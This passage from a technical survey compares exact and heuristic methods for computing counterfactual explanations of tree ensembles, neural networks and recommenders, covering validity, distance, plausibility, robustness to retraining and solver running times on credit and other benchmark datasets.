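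The largest discrepancy is on Give Me Some Credit, where Němeček and colleagues found a valid counterfactual for 60% of people with LiCE, ten times the share in the table. On German Credit, testing only refused cases raises the validity of one version of FACE from 28% to 100%. On Give Me Some Credit, however, Sabu and colleagues note that the usual threshold of 0.5 refuses almost everyone, so leaving out the accepted cases would barely change the sample.

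LiCE's two-minute limit does not fully explain its lower result in the new comparison either. The original 60% was obtained under the same limit. A slower computer could have lowered the figure, but faster methods also did much worse. The same version of FACE fell from 99% to 9% and PROPLACE from 99% to 48%, although both had median times below seven seconds.

LiCE's average negative log-likelihood on this dataset was 18.3 in the original paper and 27.4 in the new one, while the figures for Adult and German Credit almost match. Because LiCE requires every answer to meet a likelihood threshold, a shift of nine units suggests that the new experiment used a different density model, threshold or data sample.

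The decision threshold may also differ between methods. On this dataset, PAR treats a score of 0.06 as an acceptance. In one test with part of the loss removed, its answers had an average score of 0.15, and 96% counted as valid. If Sabu and colleagues held the other methods to 0.5, PAR had an easier task. With the full loss, the average score was 0.91, so the generator does not always need the lower threshold. However, local search can undo changes until an answer only just passes it.

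The low scores also raise doubts about which outcome counts as acceptance. The dataset's original label is 1 for the roughly 7% of borrowers who fell seriously behind on their payments. A classifier trained on that label would give most people scores near zero, as Sabu and colleagues describe for acceptance. If they kept the original coding, PAR's suggested changes would have made reliable borrowers resemble those who fell behind. The results on this dataset therefore don't establish which method is better, and someone would need to rerun both with the same classifier, threshold and labels to find out.

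## What is lost without a proof of optimality

The comparison of PAR with LiCE was inconclusive because their classifiers, thresholds and labels differed. When the classifier and the cost function are fixed, a proven minimum gives a firmer basis for comparison, because it shows how much more change than necessary a heuristic's counterfactual requires of a person.

Supporters of exact methods compare heuristic answers with the proven minimum to argue that heuristics overstate what people must do, and overstate it more for some people than for others. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, add that this unevenness can create or worsen unfairness. Defenders of heuristics reply that an answer close to the minimum is good enough, because the cost function is only a rough guess at how hard each change is.

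### How far heuristics exceed the minimum

Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with feature tweaking, an older heuristic for tree ensembles, on eight datasets. On each, they trained a forest of 100 trees of depth 5 and explained 20 cases. The total L1 distance of the heuristic's counterfactuals was 1.4 times that of the proven optima for phishing websites, 4.5 times for COMPAS, 4.8 for German Credit, 10.2 for credit card defaults, 15.9 for Adult and 31.7 for online news articles. On the other two datasets, feature tweaking found no valid counterfactual.

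Feature tweaking works on one tree at a time. It looks for the smallest change that sends the case to a leaf with the desired outcome, then checks whether the whole ensemble changes its decision. Suppose the lender in the loan example raises its threshold from 1.0 to 1.5. An income of 41 satisfies Tree 1 and a debt of 15 satisfies Tree 2, but each change alone gives a total of 1.0, so feature tweaking fails. The counterfactual (41, 15) exists, but finding it requires considering both trees together.

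The largest ratios partly reflect very small minimum costs. In a separate experiment by Parmentier and Vidal, the average optimal cost on the news articles was 0.01, with features scaled from 0 to 1. A ratio of 31.7 could then mean moving one feature by about a third of its range.

Khouna and colleagues ran a larger test with an exact method that maps a forest's decision regions in advance. They explained 1,000 cases per forest, again with 100 trees of depth 5, and averaged the results over five random seeds. LIRE searches only live regions, which are those that contain a training example. EECE improves on feature tweaking and adds live regions to its candidates. The table gives each heuristic's distance as a multiple of the minimum and, in brackets, the share of cases where it found no valid counterfactual.

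| Data | Feature tweaking | LIRE | DiCE | EECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.6 (93%) | 2.3 | 2.8 (2%) | 1.2 |
| COMPAS | 1.0 (41%) | 1.1 | 1.0 (15%) | 1.0 |
| FICO | 1.0 (63%) | 1.3 | 1.3 (17%) | 1.3 |
| Diabetes | 3.2 (79%) | 2.4 | 4.4 (1%) | 1.1 |
| Seeds | 1.9 (79%) | 3.4 | 4.8 (1%) | 2.3 |

The ratios cover only the cases a method solved, so feature tweaking's ratio of 1.0 on FICO applies to 37% of cases, probably the easiest. All four heuristics came close to the minimum on COMPAS and FICO, where every feature in this test was categorical or binary and there were few possible answers. They did worse on small datasets whose features take many distinct values. The seeds dataset has only 210 examples, which leaves LIRE few live regions to search.

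Data preparation matters too. Feature tweaking's ratio on COMPAS was 4.5 in Parmentier and Vidal's earlier study, which kept two numerical features, and 1.0 in Khouna and colleagues' study, which kept none.

EECE's results are the best evidence for the view that near-optimal answers are good enough. With 1,000 trees of depth 10, the changes it proposed were on average 1.05 times the minimum required on the diabetes data, 1.11 times on breast cancer and 1.21 times on seeds. A lender using it on a forest of that size would overstate the required change by 5% to 21% on average. An exact method was needed to establish this, because EECE does not report how close its answers are to optimal.

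An average can hide large differences between people. Khouna and colleagues list the answers for four breast cancer cases, in which each feature is a whole-number score for some property of the cells. Adding up the changes in the scores gives these costs:

| Case | Minimum | LIRE | DiCE | EECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 20 | 22 | 9 |

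Case 3 needs half as much change as case 1, but LIRE and DiCE both report a larger change for it. An auditor using either method to check whether one group has to change more than another could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Four hand-picked cases do not show how often such reversals happen, but they show that heuristic errors do not always cancel out when people are compared.

On case 1, the exact methods, OCEAN and the method of Khouna and colleagues, also returned different counterfactuals, both with a cost of 8.

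### Whether a rough cost function deserves a proof

In the loan example, the solver proves that an income of 41 is optimal because it has a cost of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for a debt of 15. If raising income, relative to paying off debt, is more than 1.67 times as hard as the formula assumes, the applicant would do better to reduce their debt, even though the proof would still be correct.

A short calculation shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose the formula never misstates the true effort by more than a factor of r in either direction. Let x̂ be the counterfactual that minimises the formula and x* the one that is truly easiest. Then:

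effort(x̂) ≤ r · cost(x̂) ≤ r · cost(x*) ≤ r² · effort(x*)

If the objective value of a heuristic's answer is h times the minimum, the bound becomes h · r². With r = 1.5, the proven optimum could take up to 2.25 times as much effort as necessary. This worst case rises to about 2.5 for a heuristic with h = 1.1 and to 10.8 for one with h = 4.8. A proof therefore adds little when the heuristic is as good as EECE on a large forest, but a lot when the heuristic's objective value is several times the minimum.

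The choice of plausibility constraint may change the answer even more than poor optimisation does. When Parmentier and Vidal added their isolation-forest constraint, the average minimum cost on the credit card data rose about 19-fold, from 0.03 to 0.56. Feature tweaking's ratio on the same data was 10.2, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

A rough cost formula is still useful for comparing people if the method applies it to everyone in the same way. An exact method does this, so a difference in cost between two groups comes from the classifier and the formula. With a heuristic, part of the difference may come from the search.

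Němeček and colleagues also point out that a lender using a random search can rerun it until it produces an explanation that suits the lender, whereas a deterministic programme gives the same answer each time. The lender could still manipulate the explanation through its choice of cost function, constraints and list of possible changes.

Someone who accepts near-optimal answers needs a way to tell which answers are near-optimal. A solver that stops with an optimality gap of 5% provides this without finishing the proof, so the lower bound matters more here than the exact optimum.

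### LiCE's comparison on neural networks

The ratios above all come from tree ensembles. For small neural networks, the fullest evidence is the experiment by Němeček and colleagues described earlier, which used 500 cases per dataset, drawn from both classes. Methods that can return several counterfactuals produced up to ten, and Němeček and colleagues kept the valid one with the highest likelihood under their sum-product network.

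The table gives the percentage of cases with a valid counterfactual, then the percentage with an actionable one. C-CHVAE is the autoencoder method described earlier, and FACE is the version that connects each point to its nearest neighbours.

| Method | German Credit | Adult | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.2 / 3.4 | 99.8 / 65.4 | 100 / 100 |
| C-CHVAE | 11.6 / 9.6 | 13.4 / 9.0 | 84.8 / 21.2 |
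| FACE | 28.2 / 11.2 | 79.8 / 45.4 | 98.8 / 14.8 |
| PROPLACE | 28.2 / 9.6 | 79.8 / 54.8 | 98.8 / 34.2 |
| Integer programme without likelihood | 99.4 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| LiCE, likelihood in the cost | 99.4 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| LiCE, median threshold | 99.4 / 99.4 | 90.6 / 90.6 | 60.0 / 60.0 |

DiCE scored 3.4% on German Credit, probably because its search left out the rules. It reached 100% on Give Me Some Credit, where the only rules were that age cannot fall and the number of dependants cannot change.

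FACE and PROPLACE probably have low validity because both produced counterfactuals in only one direction, from the undesired class to the desired one, and so failed automatically for everyone in the other class. This would explain why their success rates are identical on all three datasets even though the two methods work very differently.

Each cell of the next table gives the average negative log-likelihood, distance and number of changed features for the valid counterfactuals. Lower is better for all three.

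| Method | German Credit | Adult | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 51.0 / 27.7 / 8.7 | 21.0 / 26.7 / 4.5 | 29.1 / 27.3 / 6.5 |
| C-CHVAE | 32.3 / 12.9 / 6.6 | 18.0 / 8.2 / 2.8 | 25.6 / 18.0 / 8.3 |
| FACE | 44.2 / 18.6 / 7.1 | 14.5 / 14.3 / 3.7 | 29.0 / 15.0 / 8.4 |
| PROPLACE | 38.4 / 24.4 / 9.0 | 15.4 / 23.2 / 4.8 | 27.9 / 12.9 / 6.4 |
| Integer programme without likelihood | 43.6 / 4.4 / 2.3 | 17.8 / 5.8 / 2.2 | 27.9 / 5.9 / 2.1 |
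| LiCE, likelihood in the cost | 28.8 / 4.4 / 2.3 | 18.1 / 5.6 / 2.1 | 25.6 / 5.9 / 2.6 |
| LiCE, median threshold | 29.9 / 4.4 / 2.1 | 12.9 / 9.7 / 3.0 | 18.3 / 11.0 / 4.4 |

The average distances of heuristic and exact methods are hard to compare because they cover different people. Suppose the closest counterfactual is at a distance of 1 for one applicant and 10 for another. A heuristic that finds a counterfactual at 1.5 for the first applicant and none for the second has an average distance of 1.5. An exact method that finds the closest counterfactual for both has an average of 5.5 and looks worse.

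Němeček and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the cases that every method solved. This left 254 cases for Give Me Some Credit, 55 for Adult and 56 for German Credit. For Give Me Some Credit, they first dropped a method that had almost no successes. DiCE's counterfactuals were respectively 4.6, 7.4 and 9.6 times as far from the factual as those of the integer programme without likelihood, and C-CHVAE's were 2.9, 2.4 and 5.6 times as far.

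The distance advantage therefore does not come from averaging over different people, but the shared cases have their own bias. On Adult they were easier, since the integer programme's average distance was 3.1 for the shared cases and 5.8 for all cases. The selection also required only validity, so some of the heuristics' answers broke rules that the integer programme obeyed.

Search error also explains only part of the ratios. DiCE spreads its answers out, C-CHVAE minimises a distance in its latent space, and FACE returns only real cases. Part of the extra distance comes from those aims. This matters less in the tree experiments, where the heuristics mostly look for small changes.

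### Keeping the likeliest of ten close answers

The integer programme without likelihood is a hybrid that needs little computation because the solver minimises distance alone, without the density model. The sum-product network is used only afterwards, to pick the likeliest of the ten or fewer solutions the solver returns.

On Adult and Give Me Some Credit, the hybrid came close to the version of LiCE with likelihood in its objective, but it fell well short on German Credit. The standard deviation of the negative log-likelihood there was 17.5 for the hybrid and 3.3 for LiCE, which suggests that the hybrid was often adequate but sometimes returned very unlikely answers. The median threshold gave likelier answers on all three datasets, but on two of them the answers were farther from the original input.

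The loan example shows why the hybrid can fall short. If debt cannot rise, the ten closest valid whole-number answers are:

- incomes of 41 to 45 with a debt of 20
- incomes of 41 to 43 with a debt of 19
- an income of 41 with a debt of 18
- an income of 35 with a debt of 15

Nine of the ten answers are variations on raising income, and each has a 1-LOF of at least 5.5. The other, (35, 15), has a 1-LOF of 1.5. A user therefore has to ask for all ten to be sure of getting a plausible one. If the limit on LOF is 1.2, none of the ten meets it. With that limit as a constraint in the programme, the solver would return (36, 15), which has a cost of 1.1 and falls just outside the list.

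More varied candidates would help. Russell's method, which forbids repeating earlier changes, would move from income to debt after one answer instead of nine. Němeček and colleagues note that choosing the likeliest of DiCE's diverse answers may also work, since its likelihoods on the shared cases were close to the hybrid's, although its distances were much larger.

With the hybrid, the user still knows exactly how much extra distance they accept for a likelier answer, provided the solver has proved the minimum. Němeček and colleagues describe an optional rule that limits the list to answers within a factor of 1 + ρ of the minimum, though they did not use it in their experiments. In the loan example, ρ = 2/3 allows every answer with a distance of up to 1.0.

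### Minimal counterfactuals after retraining

The strongest reason to doubt the value of a proven minimum is that the closest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary. If a lender retrains its model while an applicant is raising their income to the suggested level, the new model may refuse them.

Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, tested whether the closest counterfactuals for random forests of 100 trees stay valid when the forest is retrained. They found the counterfactuals with OCEAN's exact formulation, retrained the forest on the same data with new random draws, and checked whether the new forest still assigned the desired class. Over forty repetitions with five cases each, 92% remained valid on COMPAS, 80% on phishing websites, 62% on Adult, between 27% and 39% on four other datasets, and 17% on spam emails.

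Forel and colleagues explain this with a simple model of voting. Let p(x) be the probability that a newly trained tree votes for the desired class at x. The number of votes for that class in a forest of N trees then follows a binomial distribution. If p(x′) is exactly one half, a retrained forest accepts x′ only about half the time, however many trees it has. Even with 400 trees, the share that remained valid was 59% on Adult and 24% on the spam data.

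Most of the observed shares are below half, probably because the solver returns the closest point that gets at least 50 of the current forest's 100 votes. Some points reach 50 only by chance, and the solver returns one of them whenever it is the closest. If p(x′) is really 0.45, a retrained forest accepts x′ about 18% of the time, which is close to the result on the spam data. That dataset has 57 continuous features, which gives the solver many chances to find a point that reaches 50 by chance.

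The remedy of Forel and colleagues is to require more votes. For a chosen risk α, they find the value p* at which a retrained forest would fail to win a majority with probability α:

P(Binomial(N, p*) ≤ N/2) = α

The programme then requires a score of at least p* instead of one half. With 100 trees and a 10% risk, p* is about 0.57, so at least 57 trees have to vote for the desired class. Only one number in the programme changes, so it is hardly slower to solve.

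This met the target on seven of the eight datasets with a small increase in distance. The spam data needed a further margin, because 100 trees give only a rough estimate of p(x′). When Forel and colleagues also added new data before retraining, the simple rule met the target on five datasets. Two of the three datasets where it missed were the smallest, with 395 and 1,000 examples.

The plausibility constraints, isolation forests and a penalty on the 1-LOF, made the counterfactuals more distant but barely more durable. Němeček and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier work in which plausibility improved robustness, so they add no separate robustness constraint to LiCE. The LOF test by Forel and colleagues was weak because it used only the ten training points nearest to the factual, but the isolation forests had no such restriction.

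The results of Jiang and colleagues for neural networks suggest that a heuristic does not reliably gain a safety margin by overshooting the minimum distance. In the experiments described earlier, they also tested every counterfactual on 20 retrained networks per dataset, and they tuned every method's settings to maximise the share that stayed valid. The table gives that share, followed by the average distance.

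| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's gradient search | 89% / 0.175 | 57% / 0.170 | 84% / 0.148 | 49% / 0.045 |
| Robust integer programme | 100% / 0.024 | 100% / 0.040 | 100% / 0.059 | 100% / 0.044 |
| PROPLACE | 100% / 0.046 | 100% / 0.039 | 100% / 0.058 | 100% / 0.057 |

On Adult, the gradient search's counterfactuals were about seven times as far from the original points as the robust integer programme's, yet fewer of them stayed valid. On FICO the distances were almost equal, but 49% of the gradient search's counterfactuals stayed valid, compared with 100% of the integer programme's. Extra distance helps only if it securely raises the classifier's score. A heuristic can also aim for this directly, and one that starts from robust training examples kept all its counterfactuals valid on all four datasets, at distances between 0.050 and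 0.073.

For a linear classifier, the constraint behind the robust programmes can be written in one line. If each weight and the constant b can shift by up to δ, the lowest possible score falls by δ for every unit of input, plus δ for the constant. With inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the counterfactual must therefore satisfy:

Σₖ wₖx′ₖ + b ≥ δ (Σₖ x′ₖ + 1)

For an input of (0.4, 0.6) and δ = 0.05, the required margin is 0.1. The worst shift is harder to find for a network with several layers, so PROPLACE alternates between two programmes.

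Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object that a limit on parameter shifts describes retraining poorly, because a network's parameters can change a lot while its decisions hardly change. For example, multiplying all the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. They instead assume that the average score across possible retrained models equals the current model's score at any point, and that these scores vary little near the real data.

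Under this assumption, a counterfactual is likely to stay valid if the points around it also have high and similar scores. Their practical measure draws k random points xᵢ near x′ and calculates:

(1/k) Σᵢ [m(xᵢ) − |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)|]

One measure of a counterfactual's stability samples points near the counterfactual x′. It takes the model's predicted probability at each point, subtracts the absolute difference from the probability at x′, and averages the results. Suppose x′ has a probability of 0.6. If three nearby points have probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the measure is 0.4. If they have 0.62, 0.6 and 0.58, it is 0.59. Any heuristic can use this measure to filter or adjust its answers, whereas a mixed-integer programme would need a copy of the network for every sampled point.

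The assumption about average scores is doubtful for the points a search returns, since the search may have chosen a minimal counterfactual because the current model happens to score it too highly. The 17% on the spam data is consistent with this bias, although that experiment used forests and Hamman and colleagues study neural networks.

Hamman and colleagues also prove that no counterfactual is safe against every possible update, because some model almost identical to the old one will reject it. Any robustness guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how the model will change. A lender can test that assumption by retraining its model several times and checking each counterfactual, whichever method produced it, against every version.

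## How large a problem exact solvers can finish

Exact methods usually finish within seconds for forests of 100 trees and for neural networks with a few dozen units. DACE, also an exact method, is much slower. It averaged 492 seconds per case on one random forest, close to its ten-minute limit, while PAR's trained generator takes about a fifth of a second. Defenders of heuristic search cite such figures as a sign that exact methods cannot cope with realistic models. Requiring the counterfactual to resemble the data can also turn a one-second problem into one that a solver does not finish in two minutes.

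### Why size is a poor guide to time

Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, but Vidal and Ferry point out that this does not make it intractable in practice. According to Němeček and colleagues, solvers can often find proven optima within hours for programmes with millions of binary variables, but some programmes with fewer than a thousand remain unsolved.

Big-M constants are one reason why two programmes of the same size can take very different times to solve. Suppose a programme allows at most two features to change, using the constraints |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ M zₖ and Σₖ zₖ ≤ 2. With M = 100, the relaxation can change a feature by 6 and count it as only 0.06 of a change, so it can change 33 features by 6 each. With M = 10, it can change only three by that amount. The larger M makes the relaxation much weaker without changing the programme's size.

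For tree ensembles, solving time depends on the number of distinct thresholds as well as the number of trees. OCEAN, the mixed-integer programme of Parmentier and Vidal, uses 500 binary variables to route a case through 100 trees of depth 5 on any dataset. Khouna and colleagues ran it on forests of that size, and it took an average of 0.6 seconds per counterfactual on COMPAS and 43 seconds on a diabetes dataset. COMPAS has nine times as many people, but its features in this test were all categorical or binary, with at most 320 possible combinations of values. The diabetes data have eight numerical features. If the trees split each one at 100 different values, they divide the space into about 10¹⁶ cells, and the solver has to rule out every cell closer to the original case than its answer.

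### Replacing thresholds with interval numbers

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* introduces CPCF, which uses constraint programming instead of linear constraints. A constraint programme has variables, each with a finite list of possible values, and rules that need not be linear. The solver repeatedly deletes values that break a rule, a step called propagation, and branches when it can delete no more.

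CPCF replaces each numerical feature with the number of the interval it falls in. If the trees in the loan example split income at 40 and 60, the income variable is 0 for incomes up to 40, 1 for incomes from 41 to 60, and 2 for higher incomes. This loses no accuracy, because all incomes in an interval give the same result at every split. A leaf that requires an income above 40 becomes the rule "if the case lands in this leaf, the income variable is at least 1", which needs no big-M constant.

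The solver reads each distance from a table that the modeller fills in beforehand. For an applicant with an income of 35, the entries for the three intervals are 0, 0.6 and 2.6, the distance to the nearest income in each. Switching to a squared distance changes only the last two entries, to 0.36 and 6.76, whereas it makes OCEAN's programme quadratic. CPCF was faster than OCEAN on every dataset under all three distances tested (the number of changed features, the absolute distance and the squared distance), and its advantage was largest for the squared distance on data with many numerical features.

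Propagation can also prove optimality without a relaxation. In the original loan example, suppose the solver has found an income of 41 at a cost of 0.6 and looks for a counterfactual with a lower cost. The tables rule out a higher income, which has a cost of 0.6, and a lower debt, which has a cost of 1.0. Only the applicant's current intervals remain, and the trees give those a total of 0.5, below the 1.0 needed for approval. The solver has therefore proved, without branching, that no counterfactual has a lower cost.

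The tables require a cost that is a sum of per-feature costs, so CPCF cannot minimise DACE's cost in this form. The paper leaves costs that depend on several features at once to future work.

### Four exact methods on ten datasets

The paper compares CPCF with three other exact methods: OCEAN, MACE (the logic-based method of Karimi and colleagues), and a method that uses maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. MaxSAT describes the whole problem with true-or-false statements. Some must hold, such as those that keep the trees' paths consistent. Others may be broken, but each carries a penalty. With income thresholds at 40 and 60, the penalty is 0.6 for breaking "income is at most 40" and 2.0 for breaking "income is at most 60". An income of 61 breaks both, which gives the correct total of 2.6.

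The experiments covered ten datasets, with between 5 and 59 columns after encoding, and three kinds of ensemble. In a hard-voting forest each tree casts one vote, in a soft-voting forest the trees add up scores, and boosted trees also add up scores but are trained one after another. The default ensemble had 100 trees of depth 5. For each dataset and setting, the researchers explained 250 cases, 50 for each of five random seeds, with a limit of 900 seconds per case. They imposed no rules about what a person could change.

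| Method | Solver | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| CPCF | CP-SAT | Soft-voting forests and boosted trees |
| MaxSAT | CaDiCaL | Hard-voting forests |
| OCEAN | Gurobi | Close to CPCF if the time to build the programme is left out |
| MACE | Z3 | Almost nowhere |

With the default ensembles, CPCF and OCEAN proved optimality for more than 99% of cases within the limit. MaxSAT was fastest for hard-voting forests, where the lender's decision is a count of votes. It did badly when the model adds up the trees' scores, because translating the arithmetic into true-or-false statements makes the problem very large. MACE was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

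Much of CPCF's speed advantage over OCEAN comes from building the programme faster. The reported times include both building and solving, and the two methods took similar times to solve. In the other study by Khouna and colleagues, which timed the steps separately, OCEAN needed 3.0 seconds of preparation on a breast cancer dataset and then 1.1 seconds per case. A lender who explains many decisions made by one model can build the programme once, which removes most of the difference.

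Fewer binary variables do not guarantee a faster search. CPCF solves about as fast as OCEAN, although it has one binary variable for every leaf, up to 3,200 in the default ensemble, compared with OCEAN's 500 for the paths.

The researchers then varied the depth from 3 to 8 with 100 trees, and the number of trees from 10 to 500 at depth 5. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so 100 trees have up to 800 leaves at depth 3 and 25,600 at depth 8, whereas adding trees increases the number of leaves only proportionally. On soft-voting forests and boosted trees, solving times rose more slowly for CPCF than for OCEAN as either depth or the number of trees increased. On hard-voting forests, MaxSAT was fastest over much of the range, but CPCF scaled better with the number of trees. These results do not cover forests without a depth limit, which is the default in scikit-learn, a widely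 used machine learning library.

Heuristics are not always faster than exact solvers. In the study by Khouna and colleagues, DiCE took 0.9 to 2.0 seconds per case and was slower than OCEAN on three of five datasets.

### What the isolation forest adds

The comparison also included OCEAN's isolation-forest constraint on soft-voting forests, with 100 isolation trees. A small refinement increases the depth of any leaf that holds several training examples by the estimated number of splits still needed to separate them, which is one for two examples.

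The table gives the share of CPCF's counterfactuals that passed the isolation-forest test without the constraint, then the median times in seconds without and with it. With the constraint, every counterfactual passed.

| Data | Plausible without constraint | CPCF, without / with | OCEAN, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96% | 4.6 / 10.9 | 10.3 / 27.0 |
| Breast cancer | 22% | 1.9 / 16.5 | 7.2 / 38.0 |
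| COMPAS | 82% | 2.0 / 17.8 | 12.0 / 48.4 |
| Credit card defaults | 70% | 3.1 / 12.9 | 15.7 / 39.9 |
| German Credit | 68% | 3.4 / 12.2 | 13.9 / 50.7 |
| Online news | 82% | 6.3 / 21.6 | 41.9 / 132.5 |
| Phishing websites | 80% | 2.1 / 9.3 | 6.8 / 28.0 |
| Seeds | 18% | 1.6 / 18.5 | 20.2 / 78.5 |
| Spam | 50% | 11.6 / 43.4 | 61.9 / 106.7 |
| Student performance | 90% | 1.4 / 9.5 | 5.8 / 25.8 |

The constraint made CPCF between 2.4 and 11.4 times slower, with the largest slowdowns on datasets that were quick to begin with. It added 6 to 17 seconds on nine datasets and 32 seconds on the spam data. A single applicant could wait that long, but an audit takes more planning. At the median time of 10.9 seconds per person, explaining the decisions for all 45,222 people in the Adult data would take about 137 hours on one machine. The cases are independent, so an auditor could divide them among several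 computers.

The share of plausible answers depends heavily on the set-up. On the credit card data, Parmentier and Vidal found that none of OCEAN's unconstrained answers were plausible, compared with 70% in the newer study. The newer study explains decisions in both directions, drops the rules about what people can change and uses the refined depth. Even within this study, CPCF and OCEAN gave different shares on five datasets, such as 22% and 26% on breast cancer. Both minimise the same distance, so most of these differences probably come from ties, where one method returned a plausible answer and the other an equally distant but implausible one.

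### Neural networks

Exact methods have a shorter record on neural networks. Mohammadi and colleagues noted in 2020 that MACE's solver might never finish on a network of about 20 units, which has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of units switched on and off. They reduced the number of combinations by calculating bounds on each unit's weighted sum. If the sum stays between 1 and 3 for every input near the factual, for example, the unit is always on and needs no binary variable. Fixing 10 of the 20 units leaves 1,024 combinations.

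In tests on networks with two hidden layers of ten units each, mixed-integer programmes with these bounds solved settings that MACE could not, such as the Adult dataset with the squared distance. They also ran faster than DiCE and found closer counterfactuals.

On the Adult and credit data, the solver's running time grew faster than DiCE's as networks became wider and deeper, although its counterfactuals remained much closer to the factual. In theory, both exact versions of the programme should find a counterfactual in every case, but numerical errors prevented this. On COMPAS with deeper networks, one version succeeded in 99.1% of cases on average and the other in 93.7%, compared with 96.4% for DiCE. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend running both versions and comparing their results.

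LiCE, the likelihood method of Němeček and colleagues, used slightly larger networks, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. These are its median times in seconds, with a solver limit of 120 seconds:

| Version | German Credit | Adult | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelihood in the programme | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Threshold at the lower quartile | 2.7 | 10.6 | 19.3 |
| Threshold at the median | 2.9 | 17.7 | 122.5 |
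| Likelihood in the cost | 3.1 | 34.4 | 132.7 |

The figures above 120 include the time to build the programme. Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features, was the quickest dataset without the likelihood model but the slowest with it. The likelihood model adds binary variables for numerical features but not for categorical ones. All the features in Give Me Some Credit are numerical, while most of the 20 in German Credit are categorical or binary. This probably explains why German Credit was 40 times faster despite having twice as many features.

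The quartile and median versions have the same variables and constraints, except for the value of the threshold. Raising the threshold increased the median solve time on Give Me Some Credit from 19 seconds to the time limit. A modeller who runs out of time should therefore try a looser threshold before looking for a smaller model.

Němeček and colleagues also tested LiCE on artificial data from three Bayesian networks, which are models that generate cases from known probabilities. With the median threshold, LiCE averaged 0.7 seconds on the smallest network, 10.7 on the medium one and 5.3 on the largest, which has 2⁷⁶ possible cases. It found a valid counterfactual for every case in all three.

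Networks of 20 or 30 hidden units are tiny by current standards, and these times say little about networks with thousands.

### A recommender and an open-source solver

Most of these results rely on Gurobi, a commercial solver. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) adapted LiCE to recommender systems and solved it with the open-source solver HiGHS. They asked which of a user's past ratings or purchases would have to be absent, or lower, for a recommended item to drop out of the top five or ten. The median time was 11 seconds. For 8.6% of the counterfactuals, HiGHS had not proved optimality after ten minutes.

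The recommender is a linear model called EASE, which scores each item by adding up weights for the user's past interactions. It needs no binary variables for hidden units, so the 11 seconds are no evidence about neural networks. The hard parts are the likelihood model and the ranking. To push item c out of the top k, the programme compares its score with that of every other item j, using a binary variable rⱼ:

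y_c ≤ yⱼ + M(1 − rⱼ) for every other item j
Σⱼ rⱼ ≥ k

If rⱼ = 1, item j must score at least as high as item c. A simpler version uses a single linear constraint, which requires the score of c to fall to the level of the item originally in k-th place. On restaurant and shop ratings from Yelp, with likelihood in the objective, the solver found a counterfactual in 88% of cases with the simpler version and 7% with the ranking version. Černý and colleagues always found one when they left out the likelihood model, so most of these failures probably came from the time limit. However, about 30% of the simpler version's counterfactuals left item c in the recommended list, because the other items' scores fell too.

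A likelihood threshold caused a different kind of failure. In several settings no user received a counterfactual, and in 98.8% of the failures the solver proved that none existed.

### Stopping early and tightening the programme

Supporters of exact methods reply that a solver can give useful answers before it finishes. In the tree-ensemble comparison, CPCF found near-optimal counterfactuals sooner than OCEAN for all three kinds of ensemble, most clearly for random forests. The MaxSAT and MACE implementations gave no intermediate answers, so a user who stops them early gets no counterfactual.

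On Give Me Some Credit, the version of LiCE with likelihood in the cost found a counterfactual for everyone. Its median time exceeded the solver's limit, so many of those counterfactuals probably came without a proof of optimality. Němeček and colleagues expect that a shorter limit would often have produced a counterfactual too.

Tighter programmes can also save time, but they take extra work. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, solve two additional problems for every hidden unit. Progress on a related problem, choosing the best few features for a regression, suggests what this work can achieve. Vidal and Ferry trace that progress from a 2016 big-M programme that handled up to a few thousand features to a 2026 branch-and-bound method that runs on graphics processors and handles up to 100,000. These gains came from methods designed for one problem, which are less flexible than a general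 solver.

### Counterfactual maps

Khouna and colleagues avoid solving a new optimisation problem for every person. A tree ensemble divides the input space into rectangular regions, each with a single decision, so the closest counterfactual is the nearest point of the nearest region with the desired decision. Their method computes these regions once, stores them in a search tree for each class, and looks up the answer for each new person. They call the result a counterfactual map.

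The loan example has three approved regions:

- income above 40 and debt above 15, at a cost of 0.6
- income up to 40 and debt up to 15, at a cost of 1.0
- income above 40 and debt up to 15, at a cost of 1.6

Suppose the search tree keeps the first region on one branch and the other two on another. The smallest box around those two contains every case with a debt of up to 15 and is at least 1.0 away from the applicant. The search visits the first branch, finds a counterfactual 0.6 away, and discards the second branch without opening it, because everything in it is farther away. This is branch and bound again, but the lower bound comes from the distance to a box instead of from a linear relaxation. On the diabetes data, a search visited an average of 711 nodes out of 4.5 million.

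The table compares the maps with OCEAN for forests of 100 trees of depth 5. The last column is the number of explanations at which the map's total time, including the time to build it, falls below OCEAN's.

| Data | OCEAN, per answer | Building the map | Map, per answer | Size of map | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.1 s | 557 s | 45 ms | 1.8 GB | 505 |
| COMPAS | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 1 ms | 0.02 MB | 1 |
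| FICO | 1.3 s | 0.9 s | 18 ms | 5 MB | 1 |
| Diabetes | 43 s | 467 s | 32 ms | 3.2 GB | 11 |
| Seeds | 5.1 s | 120 s | 9 ms | 1.1 GB | 24 |

A lender that explains thousands of decisions would quickly make up the building time. The timings come from 1,000 queries per forest, and Khouna and colleagues added randomly generated inputs when the test set was too small. The seeds test set has only 42 cases, so most of the queries for that dataset were randomly generated.

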